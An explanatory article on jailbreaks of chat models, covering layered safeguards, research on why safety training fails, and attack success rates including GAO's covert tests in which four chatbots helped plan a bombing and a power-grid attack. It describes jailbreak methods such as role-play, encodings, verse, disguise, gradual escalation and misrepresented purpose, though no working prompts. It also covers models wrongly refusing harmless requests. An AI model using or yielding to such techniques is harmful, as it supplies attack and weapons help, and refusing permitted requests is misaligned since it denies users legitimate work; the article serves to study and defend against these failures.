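# Jailbreaks of chat models and the limits of external filters, circuit breakers and overrides

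## What stands between a user and a harmful answer?

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer users in conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. Developers also give their models safety training, which teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. No developer has eliminated this weakness through training. According to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the audit agency of the US Congress, no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards in place.

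Developers therefore add further defences. External filters check the model's input and output. Circuit breakers alter the model's internal workings so that a harmful answer breaks down as it forms. Overrides act from outside the model to replace its answer or cut off the user. All of these defences have difficulty with adaptive attackers, who know or learn how a defence works and change their attack to suit it.

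### One request, from the chat window to the account log

Suppose someone asks a chatbot app for instructions for making a nerve agent. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, describe three layers the request may pass through. The innermost is the model, with the refusals it learned in training. The next is the developer system, which other companies' software reaches through an application programming interface (API). The outermost is the consumer app, where the user logs in and types. Each layer can act on both the prompt and the answer. All of these controls are optional, so the protection depends on which ones the companies involved have switched on.

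Before the model answers, the app may check the user's age, add a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) and run an external filter over the message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a filter made of classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. They check every request to the Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models and everything else the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results. The vendor controls this stage in its own app, but over the API, more of the choice falls to the company building a product on the model. Steel and colleagues note that OpenAI offers developers its moderation filter as a separate service that is off by default. Google's API, by contrast, runs its own child-safety classifier.

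If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it. The developer who trained the model controls this stage, and every product that runs on the model inherits the result.

An output filter can then read the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it, and stop it partway through. Reading every answer takes computing time, so *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a filter, Jev, that checks only some answers. Jev scores each prompt for harmfulness and immediately blocks those above an upper threshold. It lets the model answer prompts in a middle range, but checks each answer before release. A prompt can therefore end in four ways: the filter blocks it at the input, the model refuses, the filter blocks the output, or the user gets an answer.

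Account monitoring is the last safeguard and works more slowly than the others. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together because some misuse shows only in the aggregate, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). It can then warn the user or close the account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that OpenAI can block a single end user of a product built on its API, but leaves it to the customer who built the product to stop that person from opening a new account. A customer with repeated violations can also lose access. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, as its *Our commitment to community safety* sets out. Monitoring usually comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it may prevent later ones.

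How much protection the outer layers add is hard to measure. Steel and colleagues had an attacker model hold 420 conversations with four chatbots, each conversation aimed at a specific harmful output such as incitement to violence. The chatbot produced the content in full in 145 of them. The attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful requests or attempts for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, was therefore 35%. Rates varied widely between chatbots. Over the API, attacks succeeded in 2% of runs against Anthropic's Haiku model and 62% against Gemini. Gemini's consumer app did no better than its API, at 67%. ChatGPT's rate fell from 62% over the API to 38% in the app, but the app was mostly serving a different model, so it is unclear whether the added protections or the change of model caused the drop. Attacks on Meta AI's app succeeded in only 5% of runs, with a classifier blocking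 attacks before the model could answer. Meta offered no public API at the time, so there is no figure for its model without the filter.

### Why refusal is a tendency and not a rule

Some safeguards are rules in code. When a user uploads an image, Anthropic checks whether its digital fingerprint matches any in databases of known child sexual abuse material. A trained refusal works differently. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave* explained early on that the company's models learn their behaviour from data and are "not programmed explicitly". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's published rules as its formal framework for model behaviour. Training pushes the model towards answers that fit these rules, but the model does not run them as a program.

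In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. Developers then train it further on examples of good conduct, including harmful prompts paired with refusals, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. Each pairing of a harmful prompt with a refusal generally makes the model more likely to refuse that prompt and others it processes in a similar way. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracks this effect with K(x′, x), which measures how strongly a training step on prompt x shifts the model's output on another prompt x′. The value is high between two harmful prompts, so a model can refuse harmful requests that never appeared in its training. It is also high between harmful prompts and prompts that merely sound harmful, so the model may also refuse a user who asks how to kill a frozen computer program.

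Models can learn shallow lessons from these pairs. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits safety answers into the refusal statement and the reason that follows it, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares models trained on a fixed refusal, on a fixed but unrelated sentence, and on safety answers written for the particular prompt. Learning the fixed refusal looked much like learning to repeat any other fixed sentence. The paper's explanation is that refusal is a thinly supported part of the model's behaviour, easy to learn and easy for later training to overwrite. This hypothesis rests on one diagnostic and applies best to models that learned from stock refusals.

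As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of the text. *Minionese* (2026) recounts how Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depended on a single direction in the space of these activations. Removing the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it produced refusals of harmless ones. Later work found whole families of such directions rather than just one. Zhao and colleagues then showed in 2025 that a model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This gives defenders a reason to read the activations directly, which they can do with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input.

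The same request sometimes gets different answers, as we would expect if refusal is a tendency. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts, without jailbreaks, to four small open models, 20 times each, varying only the random seed and the temperature, a setting for how much chance enters the choice of words. Depending on the model, the verdict on its response changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts. These figures should be discounted somewhat because a change from refusal to a partial answer counted as a flip, part of the variation came from the model that did the grading, and by far the least stable category was requests for copyrighted text, which models arguably may not need to refuse. Requests about self-harm were almost perfectly stable.

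OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for the other layers to catch.

### What each added defence does, and where

An external filter is a separate system that checks what goes into or comes out of the chat model and can block it. It is often a smaller AI model trained on examples of allowed and forbidden text. Because it is separate, the vendor can retrain it without changing the chat model, and an attacker has to get past both. Some vendors now use probes alongside text filters; OpenAI did so for GPT-5.6, calling them "activation classifiers".

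A circuit breaker is a form of training, not a switch that someone throws. It makes the model's activations break down when the model begins to produce harmful content. The effect is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it is present wherever the model runs. Ordinary safety training teaches the model to refuse a request, while circuit-breaker training targets the internal state that accompanies a harmful answer, whatever wording led to it.

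"Override" has no settled technical meaning. Here it means an action from outside the model that supersedes its answer or ends access, such as a cut-off, a switch to another model or an account suspension. Filters and overrides often work together. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have similar switches, but users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Anthropic says API customers get no switching until they set it up, and that the block stays in place with or without it.

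*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends fixed controls wherever a security property can be specified outside the model, because such controls do not depend on the model reasoning correctly under attack. Account suspension is one such control, since a suspended account gets no answer however the prompt is worded. But the decision to suspend usually relies on a text classifier, which can be wrong.

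A filter can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a defence wrongly blocks, so a filter that stops 3 of 100 innocent chemistry questions has a rate of 3%. In the Jev experiments, the input filter blocked 24 harmless prompts from a test set of questions that only sound dangerous. A false negative is a harmful request that the filter misses. A vendor can reduce false negatives by blocking more requests, and Anthropic did this deliberately when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more carefully drawn rules, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its own testing.

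### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the attacker's position

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its rules. Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in other content, such as a web page or an email, to take control of what the model does, and the user is often the victim. For example, someone asks a chatbot to summarise a page that contains hidden instructions to send the user's files elsewhere. This can work because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and the web page as one stream. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre notes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the technology does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. The two attacks can be combined by planting a jailbreak in the hidden text, but they need different defences. Limiting what the model may do with a user's files helps against injection but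 does not stop a user from getting a forbidden recipe. What follows is about jailbreaks.

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model's weights and calculate which changes to an input make a refusal less likely. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's answers, as any ChatGPT user does, and has to learn by trial and error. Repeated attempts help a good deal, so an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts.

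Universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain, are the most valuable to attackers because they have to be found only once. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as universal if its attack success rate is above 75% in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Their test is static, meaning it uses a fixed set of attacks that were not designed against the particular defence. They left out methods that query the target repeatedly and adjust to its responses, as an adaptive attacker would. A model can pass a static test and still be vulnerable to an adaptive attacker, and Timm and colleagues warn that meeting their standard does not guarantee a secure model.

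### Open-weight models

Everything said so far about filters and overrides applies only when the vendor runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and whoever runs it can leave out the input filter, the output filter, the account system and the switch to a weaker model. A company that hosts an open-weight model for the public may well add all of these, but a user it blocks can download the same model and run it without them, and the developer receives no log of the conversation. Misuse of open-weight models is therefore harder to prevent and to trace, according to the summary of the 2026 safety report in IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*.

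Only the defences inside the weights remain, and anyone who holds the weights can tamper with those too. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that others can retrain a released model to get round its built-in safeguards, and that nobody can contain it after release. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why retraining works. It found that copying MLP layers from safety-trained models into versions without that training recovered at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying attention layers did. Refusal that depends mostly on one type of component is easier to damage.

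One response to jailbreaks is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the pre-training data, so that an attacker has less to unlock. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained this way. Adding circuit breakers made these models more resistant to attacks on their activations, but improved their resistance to retraining only slightly, if at all.

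## What did the 2023 studies show, and why did safety training give way?

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users were sharing prompts on social media that got round its refusals. Two papers from 2023 did most to make these prompts a subject of research. The first, published in February, showed that a few ideas from ordinary computer security could defeat OpenAI's defences at the time. The second, published in July, proposed two reasons why safety training fails, which researchers still use to explain jailbreaks. The models in both papers are long out of date, but researchers can use the proposed reasons to make predictions about newer models too.

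### Ideas borrowed from computer security

*Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that a model trained to follow instructions behaves somewhat like a computer program. Such a model can store a piece of text under a name, join pieces together, carry out steps in order and choose between steps. The paper adapts to chat models three methods that malicious programs have long used to hide their purpose from scanning software. Broadly, an attacker can disguise the telltale content, deliver it in parts or place it inside a simulated world, which for a chat model means a piece of fiction.

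The paper tested these attacks on OpenAI's models in 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product endorsements. OpenAI's defences were an input filter, an output filter and training that made the model give a useless answer. An attack succeeded only if it triggered none of them. Disguise and fiction succeeded in all 25 scenarios, and delivery in parts succeeded in 24. Each prompt took at most ten attempts to write and needed no special expertise.

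The near-perfect score overstates the effect of the attacks, because requests for scams and fake endorsements always succeeded without one, as did 60% of the phishing scenarios. The attacks therefore made a difference in only about half of the 25 scenarios. The paper suggests that OpenAI may not have counted scams and endorsements as malicious. On hate speech and conspiracy theories, though, the defences stopped every plain request but none of the attacks.

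Kang and colleagues also argued that criminals would have an economic reason to look for jailbreaks. They estimated that a person costs about 10 cents per personalised message, based on a low call-centre wage and the length of a typical call, while a model could write a scam email for between 0.64 and 1.6 cents. Human raters gave ChatGPT's emails an average of 4.4 out of 5 for convincingness, against 2.3 for those of a weaker OpenAI model. The cost estimates are rough because they compare an email with a phone call and leave out the work of finding the jailbreak, though an attacker who turns a jailbreak into a template can spread that work over thousands of messages. Fraud also has costs besides writing the message.

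The researchers told OpenAI about the attacks in January 2023, and OpenAI changed its defences so that many of the original prompts stopped working. Modified versions still worked, which suggests that the weakness extended beyond those particular prompts.

### Competing objectives

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, looked for the weakness in how developers train chat models. A model is trained to predict text well, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but an attacker can make them conflict by pairing a harmful request with instructions that seem innocent and yet leave no room for a refusal. The paper calls this "competing objectives".

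Two parts of the training then help the attacker. Developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to follow the added ones. Pre-training also makes the model more likely to continue an answer that has started in a willing tone, because in ordinary text people who have just agreed to help seldom refuse in the next sentence.

The conflict is visible in the formula that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4. In simplified form, training tries to maximise

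reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pre-training text)

The reward is an estimate of how highly human raters would score the answer. The distance, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those it had before this stage of training. The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. β and γ set how much the distance and the last term count. Without these two terms, training might raise the model's scores but erase much of what it had learned. But they also make safety one consideration among several. Where the earlier model would very probably have complied, a refusal needs a reward high enough to outweigh the penalty for moving away from that model.

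If this explanation is right, an attack should fail when its added instructions no longer conflict with refusing. Wei and colleagues tested this with 32 harmful prompts, taken from tests in which OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked their own models to find weaknesses. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 3% of them. One simple attack raised the figure to 22%, but only to 6% when a neutral instruction replaced the conflicting one. A second attack raised it to 25%, but the attack never worked when the researchers reversed its instructions. The results fit the explanation, but the sample is small, and the difference between 22% and 6% is the difference between seven prompts and two. On Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the first attack never worked in either version. The second worked on 16% of prompts, and on none when reversed.

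### Mismatched generalisation

The other proposed cause is that a model's abilities extend beyond its safety training. In pre-training, a model learns minor languages, technical codes and unusual formats from an enormous range of text. Safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary prose, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes the result as regions of forbidden territory that safety training does not cover.

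Some weaknesses should therefore appear only when a model becomes capable enough to have them. Wei and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo on requests written in a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo understood little of them. Its answers were unclear or off topic for 91% of the prompts and harmful for 3%. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34% of the prompts, while Claude v1.3 gave them to 38%.

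This is the best evidence in the paper, because GPT-4 had gone through extensive safety training and refused plain requests as reliably as the smaller model. It is still indirect, because neither company publishes its training data and outsiders cannot check whether the safety training lacked encoded requests. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only from the models' behaviour.

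The strongest attacks exploited both causes at once. The best combination got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 94% of the 32 prompts, and the best one for Claude v1.3 reached 84%. On another 317 prompts that the researchers had not seen when designing the attacks, the best rates were 93% for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude. A later paper, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), builds on this by hypothesizing that attacks a model resists individually can succeed together, because the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training.

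On each model, each of the 32 prompts drew a harmful answer under at least one of 28 attacks. Wei and colleagues call taking the best result from this fixed list an adaptive attack, but a truly adaptive attacker would be more dangerous. They also counted any harmful answer that stayed on topic, without grading its accuracy, so the figures measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how often the attacker learned something useful.

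The same two causes help to explain other attacks of that year. Users shared role-play prompts online in which the model was to play a character free of its usual rules, and Wei and colleagues attributed the success of these prompts largely to competing objectives. Other users translated requests into languages that safety training had covered poorly, a clear case of mismatched generalisation. Zou and colleagues (2023) automated the search for adversarial text using open-weight models, and found that the text often worked on closed models too. The two causes explain these automated attacks less well, since the text may be meaningless to a human reader.

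### Would larger models or more safety training help?

Wei and colleagues argue that size alone will not solve either problem. A larger model trained on the same formula still has to trade safety against its other objectives. Mismatched generalisation may even get worse, since safety training has to cover each new ability. GPT-4, for example, could not reliably follow requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher, but Wei and colleagues expected that a successor might.

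In their tests, the newer model, GPT-4, was easier to attack through an encoding than GPT-3.5 Turbo but harder to attack through role-play. The most successful role-play prompt from a public jailbreak site worked on 97% of the harmful prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 75% with GPT-4. The two models also differ in their training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size.

More safety training helps against the attacks it covers. The role-play prompt that often worked on GPT-4 never worked on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic appears to have trained against harmful role-play. But Claude also refused a harmless question asked through the same role-play, and it remained vulnerable to encodings and combined attacks. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as a general trade-off in which more safety feedback tends to make models refuse too much, while new jailbreaks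 appear faster than developers update their models. *SG-Bench* (2024) adds that safety-training data cannot cover every type of prompt a model will receive.

Mismatched generalisation looks like a problem that developers can reduce but may never eliminate. Wei and colleagues say that scaling up models may make it worse unless developers extend safety training to match. Competing objectives seem harder to train away. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may have to bring human values into pre-training itself, rather than add them at the end. They also argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter can catch a harmful request written in an encoding only if it can read that encoding.

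### Requests in verse

If mismatched generalisation is still a problem, an unusual style alone should weaken refusals in recent models. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested this by putting harmful requests into verse. They tried 25 models from nine developers, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sent each request once, with no follow-up messages.

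The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, on subjects such as cyberattacks and weapons. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 62% of them. The researchers also had a language model turn 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard safety benchmark into verse. These poems are better evidence because each can be compared with its prose original. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 8% for the prose to 43% for the verse.

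The differences between developers were very large:

| Developer | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% |
| Google | 9% | 66% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% |

All of these developers' models can understand poems, so that ability does not by itself make a model unsafe. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently did something in training that carried over to verse much better than the other developers' training did, although the study does not identify what. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the 2023 work, that safety training hardly extends beyond the forms it has covered.

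Some of the better models gave unsafe answers to the hand-written poems much more often than to the machine-written ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 45% of the hand-written poems and 10% of the machine-written ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 for 35% and 5%. GPT-5 had a smaller gap, at 10% and 6%. Skilful writing may account for some of the difference, but the two sets also contain different requests.

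Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models refuse more often than larger ones from the same developer. They suggest that a small model may not understand what the poem is asking for, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to read encoded requests. In the GPT-5 family, the rate of unsafe answers to the 1,200 verse prompts rose from 1.5% for the smallest model to 6% for the largest. The pattern reversed in OpenAI's two open-weight models, where the smaller gave unsafe answers to 23% of the same prompts and the larger to 9%.

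These rates probably overstate the practical help an attacker would get. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and they counted an answer as unsafe even if it only went along with a harmful request and gave no usable instructions. The study also tested the models only at their default settings and did not examine the filters a company might place around them. The effect is not limited to poetry. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) describes follow-up work in which folktales worked slightly better than poems, and suggests that a model can understand a restyled request well enough to answer it while failing to apply its safety training.

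### Conversations instead of single messages

Wei and colleagues left open how well models would resist an attacker who keeps talking. A person whose request fails can rephrase it, invent a context, or start with a milder request and work up. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested this on 15 closed models for the technology company Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table gives the attack success rates for some of the models.

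| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |

Most of the models in the table did far worse in conversations than on single messages. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally safe on single messages, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude when the attacker could adapt. Amazon's models did better in conversations, which suggests that the two tests differ in more than the number of chances the attacker gets. Conley and Chang sort the single prompts and the conversations into different categories, so the choice of requests may explain some of the gap.

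Role-play was the most successful of the five conversational strategies they analysed, with an average success rate of 30% across the models. It is one of the oldest jailbreaks, and it still worked after three years of training against it. Gradual escalation, where the attacker moves towards the harmful request in small steps, succeeded in 20% of attacks.

Newer and larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.4 did about as well in conversation as the older GPT-5.2, and the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 failed half as often as the full model. Claude Opus 4.6, with a failure rate of 16%, did somewhat worse than Opus 4.5. A setting sometimes mattered more than the choice of model. When Grok 4.1 Fast reasoned before answering, its failure rate in conversation fell by half but was still high.

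Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need more protection. Its researchers picked many of the prompts because they were known to work, so the rates don't estimate how often ordinary misuse succeeds. They tested the models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product would include. Many of the single-message failures were fairly mild, with profanity and hate speech among the weakest areas. These are reasons to treat the absolute figures with caution, but they don't account for the differences between models that faced the same test.

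Other Cisco tests had similar results. In an earlier study of eight open-weight models, Cisco found that attacks over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single messages. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. This result doesn't establish how much the information would have helped an attacker.

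### What has improved since 2023

Developers also test refusals and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on one of these cards, Opus 4.5 gave a harmless response to 99.78% of clearly forbidden requests. Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum to be usefully compared. The same model failed in 11% of Cisco's conversational attacks.

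GPT-4 already refused nearly all of the plain requests that Wei and colleagues tried in 2023, so a near-perfect score on plain requests is also less of an advance than it seems. The improvement has been in resistance to jailbreaks. Across all 30 methods in that study, including the controls, GPT-4 gave harmful answers about 31% of the time. In Cisco's single-message tests, the rate was 3% for GPT-5.4 and between 2% and 4% for the Claude models. The tests used different attacks and requests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the choice of prompts alone is unlikely to explain a change this large. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are firmer evidence of progress because the company tested both on the same set of jailbreaks, although it was testing its own models.

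Some of the progress has come without a rise in false refusals. Claude v1.3 refused even harmless questions when they were part of a role-play, whereas Opus 4.5 refused only 0.23% of harmless requests in Anthropic's tests. But according to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, that model refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

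A new model does not always improve on the last in every respect. Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better overall than its predecessor, but was slightly more vulnerable when someone else had written the start of its answer. This resembles the weakness that Wei and colleagues traced to competing objectives. In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model behaved in line with Opus 4.8 over several turns, and that some of its answers were more detailed than was desirable. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's app improved the model's responses.

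The best models are now generally harder to jailbreak, but a persistent amateur can still do it. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also runs an AI security company, said in a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express that determined people can get past the safeguards, "sometimes without significant effort". Anthropic replied in the same article that it does not rely on the model's training alone, and that an attacker who gets past one layer of protection still faces the others.

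## What is known about chatbots helping with drug trafficking and other crimes?

Most of the tests described so far count how often a model fails to refuse. They don't measure whether a criminal could have used the answers, which a jailbreak may have made worse, or whether a search engine would have found the same information. There is almost no public evidence on either question for drug trafficking, though there is more for violent attacks. The most important source on those is *Artificial Intelligence*, an account of covert tests that the audit agency GAO released in November 2026.

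### Drug trafficking and drug use

According to Wikipedia's article on large language models, a researcher reported in 2024 that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, gave him or her information on how to set up a drug trafficking operation. This is a second-hand account of one person's claim, and the information could have been anything from common knowledge about smuggling to a workable plan.

No well-known police or press investigation documents a trafficking operation that depended on a chatbot's advice. Traffickers may still use chatbots. Much of their work, such as translating messages or keeping accounts, looks ordinary on its own, and a chat model would help with it without a jailbreak as long as nobody mentioned drugs. But a trafficker also needs suppliers and trustworthy partners, which a model can't provide by answering questions.

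Advice on taking drugs is a separate problem, with different users and harms. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had researchers pose as 13-year-olds and ask ChatGPT about drugs and alcohol, eating disorders and self-harm. ChatGPT often warned against the activity but then gave detailed advice. When it refused, the researchers could get an answer by claiming a harmless purpose. The group then repeated its questions and judged 53% of 1,200 responses dangerous.

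OpenAI did not directly dispute the figures. It replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations, and that a conversation can begin harmlessly and then change. The 53% reflects the group's own judgement of what is dangerous and covers all three subjects, so it isn't a failure rate for questions about drugs. It also has no bearing on trafficking, because the person at risk in these conversations is the teenager who asks, and advice that is useless to a criminal can still harm a teenager who follows it.

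### How GAO tested four chatbots

Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked GAO to find out how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security and the economy. The agency normally reviews the work of government departments, but this time its investigators tested private companies' products without telling the companies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

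GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They tried two scenarios, each on two of the chatbots: a bombing intended to kill many people and an attack on the power grid intended to damage the economy. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO picked the four platforms from survey and web traffic data and assigned them to the scenarios at random. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, all consumer models available in spring 2026. GAO withheld the prompts and did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan.

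The investigators triggered safeguards in all four chatbots. Both chatbots in the bombing scenario refused at first and later gave the information, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. One of the two in the grid scenario refused a request about materials and then answered it. The investigators used common jailbreak techniques, so a criminal would not have had to invent a new one.

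Some safeguards acted only after the investigators had received an answer. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two other companies' chat histories lost some of their text, and the investigators could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. A user who had saved the answers would still have them.

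Each chatbot produced usable information in less than 12 hours. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so 12 hours isn't an estimate of what a beginner would need. The agency says the information was not new, and that the danger is how quickly a chatbot can combine scattered facts into a plan.

### The experts' verdict and the errors

The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's information technology and cybersecurity audits, describes showing the bomb instructions to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that the device would detonate. Other experts told GAO that the grid attacks would have an effect, according to FedScoop.

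These checks provide better evidence than most jailbreak studies, including the poetry study, which used language models as judges. A bomb squad commander can recognise a design that looks right but isn't. But the investigators changed some of the checks for safety and left some instructions untested, International Business Times UK reports. They also judged whether the information could help someone plan an attack, which is a lower standard than whether the attack would succeed.

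The plans also contained mistakes. During site visits, the investigators found that one map had roads in the wrong places and that another plan did not account for high walls, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). Another mistake was a date chosen to coincide with a public event that was not scheduled for that day. GAO still considered the plans largely viable.

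Walsh told Cybernews that the errors were in the grid plans and that the two chatbots in the bombing scenario did not hallucinate, or make up facts. This is hard to reconcile with the mistaken date, since Homeland Security News Wire attributes exact dates to the bombing plans, but he may have meant only the instructions for the device. A model can be reliable on chemistry that many textbooks cover and still be unreliable about a particular street. An attacker can correct mistakes about a place by visiting it, as the investigators did, but a beginner has no safe way to check a bomb design. The chatbots in these tests therefore seem to have been most accurate on the information an attacker would find hardest to check.

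### Few harmful answers can be enough

One company reviewed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. Its representatives said that about a third got harmless answers, about a third were refused, and in other cases the model steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh responded, in an interview with GAO's own video team, that the investigators still got what they wanted.

OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses, according to International Business Times UK, and acknowledged that three fell short of its policies, according to FedScoop. If we counted each response as a separate attempt, the attack success rate would be less than 1%, yet GAO got information from ChatGPT that could be used in an attack.

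The gap may exist because a few harmful answers supplied everything that mattered, or because the investigators built much of the plan from answers that broke no rule. Questions about a public building or a delivery van are usually innocent. In the second case, better refusals of harmful requests would help less than OpenAI's count suggests, since a model that screens each question separately will pass most of them. OpenAI says its models should refuse when the context shows illicit intent, even if they could otherwise give the same information. But the user supplies most of the context and can lie about it. According to AP, Anthropic did not dispute in its letter to the agency that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request.

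### The companies' objections

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok) replied in writing. They described improvements to their safeguards, and two of them also questioned what the tests could show.

Anthropic objected that the chatbots had faced different scenarios, so comparing them would be meaningless. GAO agreed and, MeriTalk reports, also accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results describe the products at one moment. These are serious limits on any claim about how often a chatbot fails. GAO tested each chatbot once, and a single success could come from a method that usually works or one that rarely does. Even if all four chatbots were equally easy to jailbreak, four successes out of four would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of only about 40%. But GAO's main claim is only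 that someone could obtain this information from each of the four products that spring, and one success with each is enough to establish that.

OpenAI raised a more damaging question when it asked GAO to make clear which details in the plan came from ChatGPT. The investigators had assembled the plans from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience. GAO referred OpenAI to further information in its methodology and repeated that ChatGPT had provided information someone could use in an attack. GAO thus defended its finding but did not settle how much of the plan came from ChatGPT. An experienced investigator knows which questions to ask and can notice missing steps and fill them in from memory. A beginner using the same chatbot might end up with a much worse plan, or one that fails for a reason they never see.

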